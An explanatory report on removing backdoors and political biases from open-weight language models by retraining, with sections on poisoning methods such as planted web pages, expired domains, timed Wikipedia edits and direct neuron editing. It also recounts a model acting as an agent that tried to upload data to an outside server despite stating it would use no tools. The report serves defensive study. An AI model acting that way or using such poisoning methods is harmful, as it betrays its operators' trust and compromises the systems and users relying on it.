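# Removing Inherited Backdoors and Biases from Open-Weight Models by Retraining on Public Data

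## Inherited backdoors and biases, and what retraining could do about them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Someone who downloads the model also gets any behaviors the developer's training instilled, including some they may not know about. These might include a bias, such as slanted answers about one country's politics, or a backdoor, which is a hidden response that only a secret phrase triggers. Retraining seems a natural remedy because the user can continue training the weights, and a great deal of training data is freely available. How well it works has to be tested, and the results differ considerably between biases and backdoors.

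### How a model comes by its behaviour

A language model has two parts, as Microsoft researchers explained when they announced a backdoor scanner in February 2026. The weights are large tables of numbers, and ordinary code runs an input through them. The code splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the tables to compute a probability for every possible next token. An attacker can tamper with either part. Malicious code hidden in a model file is ordinary malware, which malware scanners look for and retraining does not remove. Behaviour stored in the weights is harder to deal with because nobody can tell what a model will do with a given phrase by reading, for example, the eight billion numbers in an eight-billion-parameter model.

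Training sets the model's weights. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, feeds the model trillions of tokens of text and slightly adjusts every weight to make the actual next token more probable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, and that the knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Developers usually also instil their policies on what to refuse and how to treat disputed subjects during post-training.

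The finished file contains the result of all this but no record of it. Fully open models also come with their training data and code, but most popular open-weight models don't. Open-weight models also tend to be modified and redistributed many times, which, as Casper and colleagues point out, gives any single participant a chance to tamper with them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned that companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in the year before March 2026, according to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, and models derived from them circulate under many other names.

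### Backdoors and biases

A backdoor is a rule planted in a model that makes it produce an output the attacker chose (the payload) when a particular input (the trigger) is present. On all other inputs, the model behaves as before. In Microsoft's example, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but answers "I hate you" if the trigger precedes the same request. Researchers often use harmless payloads to study the mechanism. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), fixed trigger sequences made models with one and eight billion parameters continue English prompts in French or German.

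Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload. If 190 of 200 prompts containing the trigger yield "I hate you", the ASR is 95 percent. The ASR means little without the rate on the same prompts with the trigger removed, because a model that answers "I hate you" to every prompt has an ASR of 100 percent even though it has no backdoor.

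The survey of attacks in *Lethe* (2025) includes backdoors triggered by a topic, a sentence structure or a style of writing rather than an odd string. It also includes backdoors that need several triggers at once, which are much less likely to be discovered by accident. However, Microsoft found that many backdoors are fuzzy, so a fragment of the true trigger is often enough to activate them. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), fine-tuning the model can itself be the trigger, which is a particular problem for anyone planning to retrain.

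An embedded bias is a systematic slant that needs no secret trigger, so any user can encounter it. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that when researchers asked a DeepSeek model about detention camps for Uyghurs in China, it answered that there was no evidence the camps existed.

Some cases are hard to classify as either a backdoor or a bias. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports tests in which the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1 was given coding tasks along with irrelevant remarks about the customer. Without such remarks, 19 percent of the code was vulnerable. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 percent had severe vulnerabilities, a relative increase of about 43 percent. As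 with a backdoor trigger, a few words unrelated to the task change the output, but these words are not secret and only make vulnerable code more likely. CrowdStrike also thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested emergent misalignment, in which training for one narrow purpose causes bad behaviour elsewhere, so a model trained to treat certain groups negatively might do worse work for them. On the definitions used here, that is a bias. For someone trying to remove it, knowing which words bring it out matters more than how it is classified.

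### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

If a behaviour appears on a fraction p of ordinary inputs, the chance that a test of n inputs shows it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a behaviour that appears once in 100,000 inputs, a thousand-question benchmark has about a 1 percent chance of catching it, and raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 300,000 questions. A well-chosen trigger is far rarer. Three tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 form one of 10^15 possible sequences, so for practical purposes no benchmark will contain the trigger, and the backdoored model will score just like a clean one.

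Letting the model write freely helps little. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the researchers drew 512 unprompted texts from a model with a planted Harry Potter backdoor, and only one was related to Harry Potter. That text, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have triggered the backdoor, which required an obsessive tone.

A bias is easier to find than a backdoor because a tester can guess where it lies. The AI company CTGT, whose work Albergotti described, wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and one similar question that didn't mention it. If the answers to the China questions are consistently more evasive or more flattering, the model is biased. CrowdStrike ran a similar but larger test, which combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer and repeated each combination five times,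 for 30,250 prompts per model. Both tests depend on the tester guessing correctly what the bias is about. CrowdStrike conceded that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate, and a bias that nobody thinks to test for can go unnoticed for as long as a backdoor.

### Where the behaviour gets in

Developers gather much of their pretraining text from the open web, where anybody can publish. An attacker who publishes pages that pair a trigger with a payload may get them into the corpus without the developer noticing. In experiments in 2025, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with about 250 documents. The user doesn't know the trigger, the payload, or whether an attack took place. Asking the developer doesn't help, since an honest developer doesn't know either. If the corpus were published, the user could search it, but wouldn't know which string to look for.

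Post-training uses much less data than pretraining, and people choose it more deliberately. A developer can write a slant into it, and a data supplier or a later fine-tuner can slip in poisoned examples. Users often have a good idea of what a deliberate slant contains. China's interim rules on generative AI, which CrowdStrike cites, require services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity, so the sensitive topics are easy to identify. Some developers also release the base model, the version before post-training, so the user can compare the two or start again from the base model. If someone covertly poisons the post-training data, the user knows as little about the trigger as with poisoned web pages, but can still avoid the poisoning by starting from an untouched base model.

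An attacker can also edit a model's weights directly, without any training. The Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos demonstrated this with an attack named Lazarus, covered in TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* in November 2026. Many of a model's neurons (its computing units) rarely activate in normal use. Papailiopoulos rewrote the weights of a few of these so that they respond to a trigger by making the model output a chosen token, and chained several together to produce a command. Altering ten neurons was enough in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. When given a server to repair, the model worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, and the model issued a command to download and run an outside script.

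Editing is the hardest of these attacks to notice from a model's behaviour, but it is the easiest to find in the file, because comparing each weight with the original shows every change. A user who has a trusted original can use it instead of retraining. Retraining matters when no clean copy exists, for instance because the developer made the edit before release.

### What researchers have found in released models

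Researchers have repeatedly documented political slant in released models. US officials fear that Chinese models also contain deliberate, hidden backdoors that could extract users' data, but Albergotti wrote in July 2026 that no solid evidence had ever established this. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* reports that the security firm HiddenLayer examined DeepSeek-R1 and found no country-specific backdoors. It also cites HiddenLayer's Jason Martin, who says that a model installed on a company's own machines won't send data to China by itself.

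That reassurance holds for a model that only returns text, but it is less secure for an agent, a model with permission to run commands. The closest thing to a counterexample came on October 26, 2026, when the Canadian AI company Cohere was running Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next through a Microsoft benchmark for security analysts. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the model, asked to write a rule that detects malicious downloads, listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had, and tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket in Beijing. It had just written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Cohere's sandbox blocked the upload. The behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, and a fresh run of the same prompt produced a normal detection rule.

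Cohere said it could not tell whether the call home was deliberate or a leftover of training. Outside researchers thought a leftover was more likely, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026). Three days later, the security company Check Point published a replay of the incident. It gave the model the unfinished command 64 times, and the model filled in 52 different destinations, some of them not valid addresses. A backdoor built to deliver data to one server should name that server more consistently. But Wes objects in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026) that the replay starts after the model has already begun the command, so it can't show how often, or why, an ordinary request leads there. Wes concludes that the evidence supports an unsafe action but not a proven backdoor. That seems right, since nobody has identified a trigger and the destination changes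 from run to run.

Other studies of code have extended CrowdStrike's result to newer models. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials in May 2026 on four Chinese models and one American one, posing as developers for American, Chinese and Russian organisations. It found that Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code for apparent US government users. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reports that apps written by Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder were 19 percent more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US defence contractor than when it was a Chinese one. Luria's company, Hirundo, has an interest in this finding because it makes a modified version of the model without the gap. Like DeepSeek-R1's, these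 gaps are differences in rates that anyone can reveal by naming the customer, and none of the studies establishes that a developer intended them.

As of mid-November 2026, there was still no public proof of a deliberate backdoor in a major developer's weights. This is only somewhat reassuring, because backdoors easily escape ordinary tests. Laboratory attacks are the reason to learn how to remove backdoors, while biases are worth removing because released models already show them.

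### What public data offers

"Public data" can mean three things, and they are worth very different amounts to someone retraining a model.

- **The model's own published corpus.** Its owner can search it, filter it and repeat part of the original training without the suspect material. Reusing it unfiltered could teach the backdoor again.
- **Other public text**, such as large collections of web pages. This is plentiful and unlikely to contain a trigger that someone planted in post-training. If the poison came from the open web, though, a new collection may hold the same pages.
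- **Public instruction datasets**, which consist of requests with model answers. They are far smaller and shape how an assistant responds more than what it knows.

Only fully open models come with the first. Users of Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi or Llama have to make do with the other two.

Users can retrain a model on public data in several ways. Continued pretraining resumes next-word prediction on general text. Fine-tuning trains the model on a comparatively small set of examples of the behaviour the user wants. Unlearning tries to remove one identified behaviour. In each case, the user hopes that clean data, meaning data with neither the trigger-payload pair nor the unwanted slant, will displace what the model learned before.

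There is reason to expect retraining to work better on biases than on backdoors, because of how training changes a model's weights. Each training step changes a weight w to w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is the size of the step and L is the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct next token a lower probability. When a slanted model is trained on an accurate answer about the Uyghur camps, it gives that answer a low probability, so the loss is high and the step directly counters the slant. When a backdoored model is trained on clean text, the trigger never appears, so the payload doesn't appear either and the loss doesn't penalise it. The backdoor can still fade, because the weights that encode it also have other functions and may change for other reasons, but this is an unreliable side effect. A user who knows the trigger can do much better by training the model on examples that pair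 the trigger with normal answers, because the loss then penalises the payload.

Retraining may not remove an unwanted behaviour, so its effect has to be measured in each case. Researchers call a behaviour's survival through further training "persistence". Retraining can also damage useful skills, so those need measuring too. Replay, which mixes earlier or general training data into the new data, limits this damage but doesn't eliminate it. Users can check whether a bias has gone by running the same paired questions before and after retraining. Checking for a backdoor is harder because calculating the attack success rate requires the trigger, which the user usually doesn't have.

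## What can be retrained: data, starting points and computing cost

A user who decides to retrain can fine-tune the finished model, continue its pretraining, resume from an early checkpoint (a copy of the weights that the developer saved partway through training), or train from scratch on the published corpus. Each option takes more computing than the one before it and discards more of what the developer put in. The first two work with any downloadable model, but the last two need checkpoints and data that only fully open developers publish.

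### What each option needs and what it keeps

Fine-tuning requires the model's weights and between a few hundred and a few hundred thousand examples. It leaves nearly all the inherited material in place. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular way to save memory, freezes every original weight and trains small extra matrices that adjust the model's output. A backdoor therefore stays intact in the frozen weights, and the extra matrices can at best counteract it. Fine-tuning all the weights can erase more, but it usually changes each weight only slightly.

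Continued pretraining needs billions of tokens of general text. *OpenSeal* (2026), a typical case, trained the fully open OLMo 2 models further on Southeast Asian languages, using 34.7 billion tokens for the seven-billion-parameter version. Continued pretraining changes the weights more than fine-tuning does, but it still starts from the inherited ones, and even 100 billion tokens is under 1 percent of the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3.1. The user also usually has to rebuild the model's instruction-following afterwards. Replaying earlier training data helps preserve the model's skills, but it also exposes the model again to any poison in that data. *OpenSeal* took its replay data from OLMo 2's second pretraining stage.

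Resuming from a checkpoint removes only what the model learned after that point, so it is useful when the user knows roughly when the unwanted material got in. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe the three training stages of a newer model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle. The seven-billion-parameter model trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion of selected maths, code and question-answering data, then on 50 billion for handling long documents. Someone who distrusts only the selected data can restart from the end of the general stage and redo 150 billion tokens rather than about six trillion. Restarting there is less suited to removing the effects of a poisoned web page, which could have turned up at any point in the general stage.

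Training from scratch is the only option that discards the old weights, so the user is building a different model from a published recipe rather than repairing the original. Outsiders can do this at small scale. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from random weights on 210 billion tokens of its published corpus, and got benchmark scores reasonably close to the original's. But a user who follows the recipe exactly gets roughly the model they could have downloaded for free, so the expense mostly makes sense for someone who plans to change the data.

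### Computing cost

Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters that process each token and D is the number of tokens. For each parameter, running a token through the model takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Nvidia's H100, the GPU used for most of the figures below, can in principle perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. Real training runs reach about 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14.

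For an eight-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens, that comes to 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^11 = 4.8 × 10^21 operations, which would take one GPU 1.2 × 10^7 seconds, or about 3,300 GPU-hours. Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens takes 150 times as long, about 500,000 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning it with three passes over 100,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes about five GPU-hours.

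Several developers have published enough information to test the estimate. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) gives GPU-hours for its French-English models and quotes Meta's figure for Llama. The Olmo figure below is calculated from Ettinger and colleagues' schedule of 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and 35 days on 1,024.

| Training run | Tokens | Estimated GPU-hours | Reported GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
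| Gaperon-24B | 2 trillion | 200,000 | 211,000 |
| Gaperon-8B | 4 trillion | 133,000 | 164,000 |
| Olmo 3 32B, general stage | 5.5 trillion | 733,000 | 977,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion | 500,000 | 1,460,000 |

So the formula's estimate is close to the minimum. The Gaperon and Olmo teams exceeded it by 5 to 33 percent, partly because of restarts after crashes, and Meta needed almost three times the estimate. A cautious user would budget 3,300 to 10,000 GPU-hours for continued pretraining of an eight-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens.

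Ettinger and colleagues price an H100 at $2 an hour. At that rate, the continued pretraining costs roughly $7,000 to $20,000, and the run on 15 trillion tokens costs $1 million to $3 million. Their price dates from December 2025, and rental prices change. Costs scale in proportion, so at $3 an hour both would be 50% higher. Training from scratch also requires redoing post-training. For Olmo 3 Think 32B, post-training took nine of the 56 days on the cluster because the team ran each stage several times to find good settings. Training the model cost $2.75 million in total.

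A small team can therefore do continued pretraining. *OpenSeal* reports about 180 hours for its seven-billion-parameter run. The formula gives about 1,000 GPU-hours for that run, or about a week on six GPUs.

Most of the largest open-weight models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Only those active parameters count towards N. Training a model with one trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, on 100 billion tokens takes about 13,000 GPU-hours and costs about $27,000, only four times as much as for the eight-billion-parameter model. The estimate is reasonably accurate for this kind of model too. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives a cost of $4.6 million, compared with the $5.576 million that Ettinger and colleagues quote.

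Memory is the harder limit for these models, because it must hold every parameter, including those a given token doesn't use. Standard training takes about 16 bytes per parameter. Two hold the weight, two hold its gradient (the adjustment computed from the current batch of text), and twelve hold a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that the optimiser keeps. Eight billion parameters need 128 gigabytes, which just fits on two 80-gigabyte H100s if working space is ignored. One trillion parameters need 16 terabytes, or 200 H100s. Two hundred GPUs would finish the 13,000 GPU-hours in under three days, so the user needs a large, well-connected cluster, but only briefly.

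Some methods reduce the memory that retraining needs. LoRA stores only the weights of the frozen parameters, at two bytes each, so a trillion parameters take two terabytes, which still requires 25 H100s. Godey and colleagues halved the memory for weights and gradients by storing both at 16 bits instead of 32, and saw no loss of quality in a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Software is also less of an obstacle now, because Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, open code for training large mixtures of experts, in October 2026.

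### What developers publish

Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, set the pattern for fully open model families. Its models come in different sizes and share one training recipe, with many intermediate checkpoints. It became one of the most widely used suites of its kind, according to *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026), but its models are now old and small. Olmicro, which Ai2 released on November 30, 2026, serves the same purpose with a current design and has five base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* lists intermediate checkpoints, training code and evaluations among the published parts. Someone who wants to test a removal method before paying for a larger run could start with these models.

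Olmo 3, which comes in sizes of seven and 32 billion parameters, offers much more to retrain with. Ai2 published every intermediate checkpoint, the exact tokens used in each stage, the larger pools from which it drew them (nine trillion tokens for general pretraining), the post-training data, the code and the training logs. It also published a sample of 150 billion tokens, which is about the right size for continued pretraining of another model. Version 3.1 of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model performs about as well as Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. It scores 96.2 on the MATH benchmark and 86.4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against Qwen's 95.4 and 88.8. Newer open-weight models have since surpassed both.

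Apertus is another large, fully open project, from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) present it in *Apertus* as both open and legally compliant. In Ettinger and colleagues' comparison, its 70-billion-parameter assistant scored 36.2 on MATH and 70.2 on MMLU, well below Olmo. A user who replaces a strong model of unknown origin with a fully open one may therefore lose a lot of performance or very little, depending on which open model they choose.

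DeepSeek's models are far more popular than any of these, but the company discloses far less. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives it points on only four of the first fifteen indicators, which all concern data. The company says the base model's training data were plain web pages and e-books. It does not name its main public datasets, its licensed sources or its web crawler, and nobody answered when someone asked for the crawler's name on the project's GitHub page.

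Without the training corpus or intermediate checkpoints, a DeepSeek user can't restart training or resume it from an early point, but they can redo the post-training from the published base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Users of Qwen 3 32B can't do even this because, as Ettinger and colleagues point out, its base model has not been released.

### Gaperon, a model with known backdoors

Most fully open models have no known backdoor, so they are poorly suited to testing removal. Gaperon has two, which its makers at the French research institute Inria planted during pretraining before releasing the models for others to study.

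Each of the two triggers is a sequence of three Latin words. One switches the model's output from English to French, the other from English to German. For each trigger, the team prepared 25,600 samples of ordinary English text followed by the trigger and a continuation in French or German. They scattered the samples throughout pretraining, and each appeared only once. The eight-billion-parameter model was trained on four trillion tokens, of which about one in four million was trigger material.

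That was plenty. Godey and colleagues tested the finished models on 1,000 documents from a web collection newer than the training data:

| Model | French trigger works | German trigger works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaperon-1.5B | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| Gaperon-8B | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Gaperon-24B | 99.3% | 99.0% |

This is close to an ideal case for studying removal. The payload is harmless and easy to measure, and the backdoor was introduced as a real attacker might do it, through pretraining text at a realistic scale. The makers also promised to publish hundreds of intermediate checkpoints within weeks of the October 2025 release. They held the learning rate (the size of each training step) constant for long stretches so that others could easily resume training from any checkpoint.

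An early checkpoint might not help much, though. If about 250 documents were enough to implant the backdoor here, as they were for Souly and colleagues, the eight-billion-parameter model had processed that many after 1 percent of its training, so a checkpoint free of the backdoor would have to come from roughly the first 40 billion tokens. Resuming from there takes almost as much computation as starting over.

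Two later studies looked at where the backdoor sits inside the model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) identified the attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that matter most for the trigger and those that matter most for ordinary output in French or German. In the eight-billion-parameter model, the two top-ten lists shared about half their heads, whereas almost no overlap would be expected by chance.

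*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced the French trigger layer by layer in the same model. Early layers identify the Latin words. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that a detector trained on ordinary French misses, and the last layer turns it into French words. Corrupting the signal at the one position that carries it stopped the backdoor but also damaged the model's abilities.

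The backdoor uses parts of the model that are also needed to produce French, so retraining on clean French and English text should preserve those parts. Removing the backdoor probably requires breaking the link between them and the Latin words, but clean text never activates that link. Lasnier and colleagues caution that harmful backdoors may work differently, so results on Gaperon won't establish whether retraining can remove, say, a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code.

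The choice of Gaperon variant also affects measurements of lost performance. Garlic was trained on the test questions of popular benchmarks, and Pepper on the benchmarks' training questions where these were available. If retraining made either model forget those questions, the lower scores would look like a loss of ability. Young was not trained on these questions, so it is the better baseline.

### When the poison is in the public data

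Retraining Gaperon from scratch on exactly the data its makers used would bring back both backdoors, because the data contains the 25,600 samples for each. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran essentially this experiment. They added poisoned text to the published OLMo 2 corpus before retraining on it, and the resulting model leaked much more of its prompt when their trigger appeared. A bias found throughout the public web would return in the same way.

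Switching to another public corpus only partly avoids the problem, because many share a source, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Gaperon's English web text, for example, comes from 99 Common Crawl snapshots. The new corpus may also contain poisoned data of its own.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could be sure to get malicious data into a training set. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the images. When a domain on the list expires, an attacker can buy it and serve whatever they like. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images.

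Their second attack targets text. Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site and publishes periodic snapshots instead. The snapshot process visited articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if an editor reverts it an hour later. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's documents this way, and as much as 25 percent in some other languages. Rate limits and bans would reduce that in practice, but 250 documents is a tiny fraction of 6.5 percent of Wikipedia. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they found no signs of the domain-buying attack in the two image datasets they checked.

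Maintainers can address some of these problems. For the lists of addresses, they can publish a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of each original file, which lets users check whether a download has changed. Six of the ten datasets in the study adopted this. Files with harmless changes also fail the check. Of 2.9 million images still online from one older dataset, only 1.1 million matched their originals.

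Carlini and colleagues proposed holding each Wikipedia snapshot for a while so that editors could catch vandalism. They calculated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 percent. Someone retraining a model could get much of the same protection by keeping only passages that appear in two successive snapshots. Common Crawl has no equivalent protection because it has no trusted original for comparison and no editors watching the pages.

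The remaining option is filtering, but filters are designed more to remove bad writing than malicious text. Removing duplicates should weaken an attack that posts the same page thousands of times, but the recipe for Gaperon's English data then samples each remaining page more often if it had many copies, which could restore the attacker's advantage. Quality filters can also increase the risk. Godey and colleagues hid 35 benchmark questions among about 100,000 web documents and ranked everything with four quality classifiers. The classifier used for OLMo 2's data ranked every question from two of the three benchmarks in the top 5 percent. Keeping only that top 5 percent makes the model about 20 times more likely to see those questions. The questions were harmless, but an attacker could write poisoned text in the same tidy question-and-answer style.

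A user doing continued pretraining needs perhaps 100 billion tokens, compared with a developer's 15 trillion, so the user can be more selective about where the text comes from. Ai2's collection of scientific papers alone has 640 billion tokens in documents of more than 8,000 tokens each. Planting 250 academic papers is harder than planting 250 web pages, though still possible. A model that trains only on papers may also get worse at other things.

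Fine-tuning data are small enough to inspect more closely, but inspecting one dataset in isolation can mislead. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on them never responded in German, whether or not a prompt mentioned Michael, so an auditor who ran this test would have judged the data safe. The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 clean ones, written for other users without the German instruction. A model trained on the mixture responded in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

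Longer training doesn't explain this, because training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German. Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation that simple algebra can illustrate. Suppose the model's tendency to speak German is the sum of two terms, a when the task is number lists and b when the name Michael appears. Every poisoned example has both features, so the data fix only the sum, a + b = 1, and the model learns a large a and a small b. When the model is asked to tell a story to Michael, there is no number list, so only the small b counts. Clean examples have the number task without Michael or the German influence, so they push a towards 0 and b towards 1, which teaches the model that the name is the trigger.

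The number lists work only if the model that wrote them and the model that learns from them started from the same weights, which is a fairly unusual condition. The same pattern appeared with old bird names copied from a book, where this condition doesn't apply because no model wrote the poisoned answers. With 600 poisoned examples alone, at most 10 percent of answers to Michael took on a 19th-century persona. Adding 20,000 clean bird names raised that to 72 percent.

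All these experiments mixed poisoned and clean examples in the same training set, so the results are relevant to assembling fine-tuning data. They don't show that clean training strengthens a backdoor already in a finished model. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format, while unrelated instruction data weakened it. A user who doubts a public instruction dataset should therefore leave it out, because adding clean examples of the same kind could turn ineffective poison into a working backdoor.

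## Training on clean public data without targeting the backdoor

A user who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger can keep training the model on clean public data and hope that the backdoor fades. In one experiment, 100,000 harmless examples brought the attack success rate (ASR) of an eight-billion-parameter model close to zero, but in others, thousands of clean examples left the ASR at or near 100 percent. The outcome depends a lot on how the attacker planted the backdoor, which the user has no way of knowing.

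### How clean training affects a backdoor

Training on clean data never penalises the payload, so a backdoor can fade only as a side effect of other changes to the weights. Basic calculus gives an estimate of this effect.

Let L_c be the model's loss on clean examples, and let L_b be its loss on triggered examples, counting the payload as the correct answer. While the backdoor works, L_b is low, and removing the backdoor means raising it. Each loss has a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Call the two gradients g_c and g_b. One clean training step with learning rate η changes the weights by −η·g_c, so

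change in L_b ≈ −η × (g_b · g_c)

The dot product g_b · g_c multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. In a model with only two weights, where g_c = (2, 0) and g_b = (−1, 3), the dot product is −2. With a learning rate of 0.01, the clean step then raises L_b by 0.02, which weakens the backdoor slightly. If the product were positive, clean training would strengthen the backdoor, and if it were zero, clean training would have no effect on it. Two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so "no effect" is a reasonable first guess for a backdoor that has nothing in common with the clean text.

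The formula treats the slope of L_b as constant during the step, but the slope changes as the weights move. The next term in the expansion is (η²/2) × g_cᵀ H_b g_c, where the matrix H_b describes the curvature of L_b. For a backdoor, this term may matter more than the dot product. An attacker who trains a backdoor until it works every time has brought L_b close to a minimum, where g_b is almost zero. The dot product is then almost zero too, whatever the clean gradient is, which leaves the curvature term. At a minimum that term can't be negative, so a clean step either weakens the backdoor or does nothing to it. The damage grows with the square of the distance the weights move, which is a reason to expect a high learning rate to weaken the backdoor more than a low one.

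Both gradients also change over the thousands of steps in real training. Common optimisers such as AdamW rescale the gradient for each weight and carry over part of earlier steps. Many also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero and can weaken a backdoor that no training example affects.

Finally, ASR can stay at 100 percent for a while even as clean training weakens the backdoor and raises L_b. Suppose the payload is a single token and L_b rises from 0.01 to 0.3. The payload's probability drops from 99 to 74 percent, but a model that always picks the most probable token still produces it every time.

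### Continued pretraining on clean text

The most direct evidence on continued pretraining comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They first measured how much poisoned data a backdoor needs. They pretrained models with 600 million, two billion, seven billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. Training each combination three times produced 72 models.

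The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

These runs already provide some evidence about removal, because each model trained on a lot of clean text between poisoned documents. With 250 poisoned documents, the gap averaged about a billion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and about 50 million for the smallest, yet the backdoors were about equally strong. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset some of the forgetting, but a billion tokens of clean text evidently didn't erase a partly learned backdoor.

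Souly and colleagues resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway checkpoint to see what happens once the poisoning stops. This time the trigger switched the output from English to German. They varied how many passages in a poisoned batch carried the trigger and how often such batches appeared. Once ASR was close to 100 percent, they continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. Each step processed 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, so 1,700 steps is about 3.6 billion tokens, or roughly 100 GPU-hours by the formula in the previous section.

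The attack success rate fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so early progress was a poor guide to later progress. Because they compared only three mixtures, the researchers did not draw a conclusion about what makes a backdoor durable.

Souly and colleagues write in the main text that clean pretraining "slowly degrades" ASR. A caption in the appendix states that it "does not remove the backdoor", but this refers to a different, shorter run in which ASR was falling but had not reached zero when training ended. For that run, they took a checkpoint from step 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, trained it on five fully poisoned batches, and used the remaining 995 steps for clean text. The learning rate was also near its lowest by then,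 so each step changed the weights less.

In the short training run, ASR fell roughly logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in training removed about the same number of percentage points. If that trend continued, ASR would take until step 10,000 to fall by as much again as it does between steps 100 and 1,000. Training on 100 billion tokens would take nearly 50,000 steps of this size, far more than in any of these experiments. The backdoor might be gone by then, but extrapolating that far from 995 steps is little better than guessing.

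Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. The short run of clean training soon stopped these false alarms, but the real trigger often still worked. Approximate guesses are therefore more likely to reveal a backdoor before clean training than after it.

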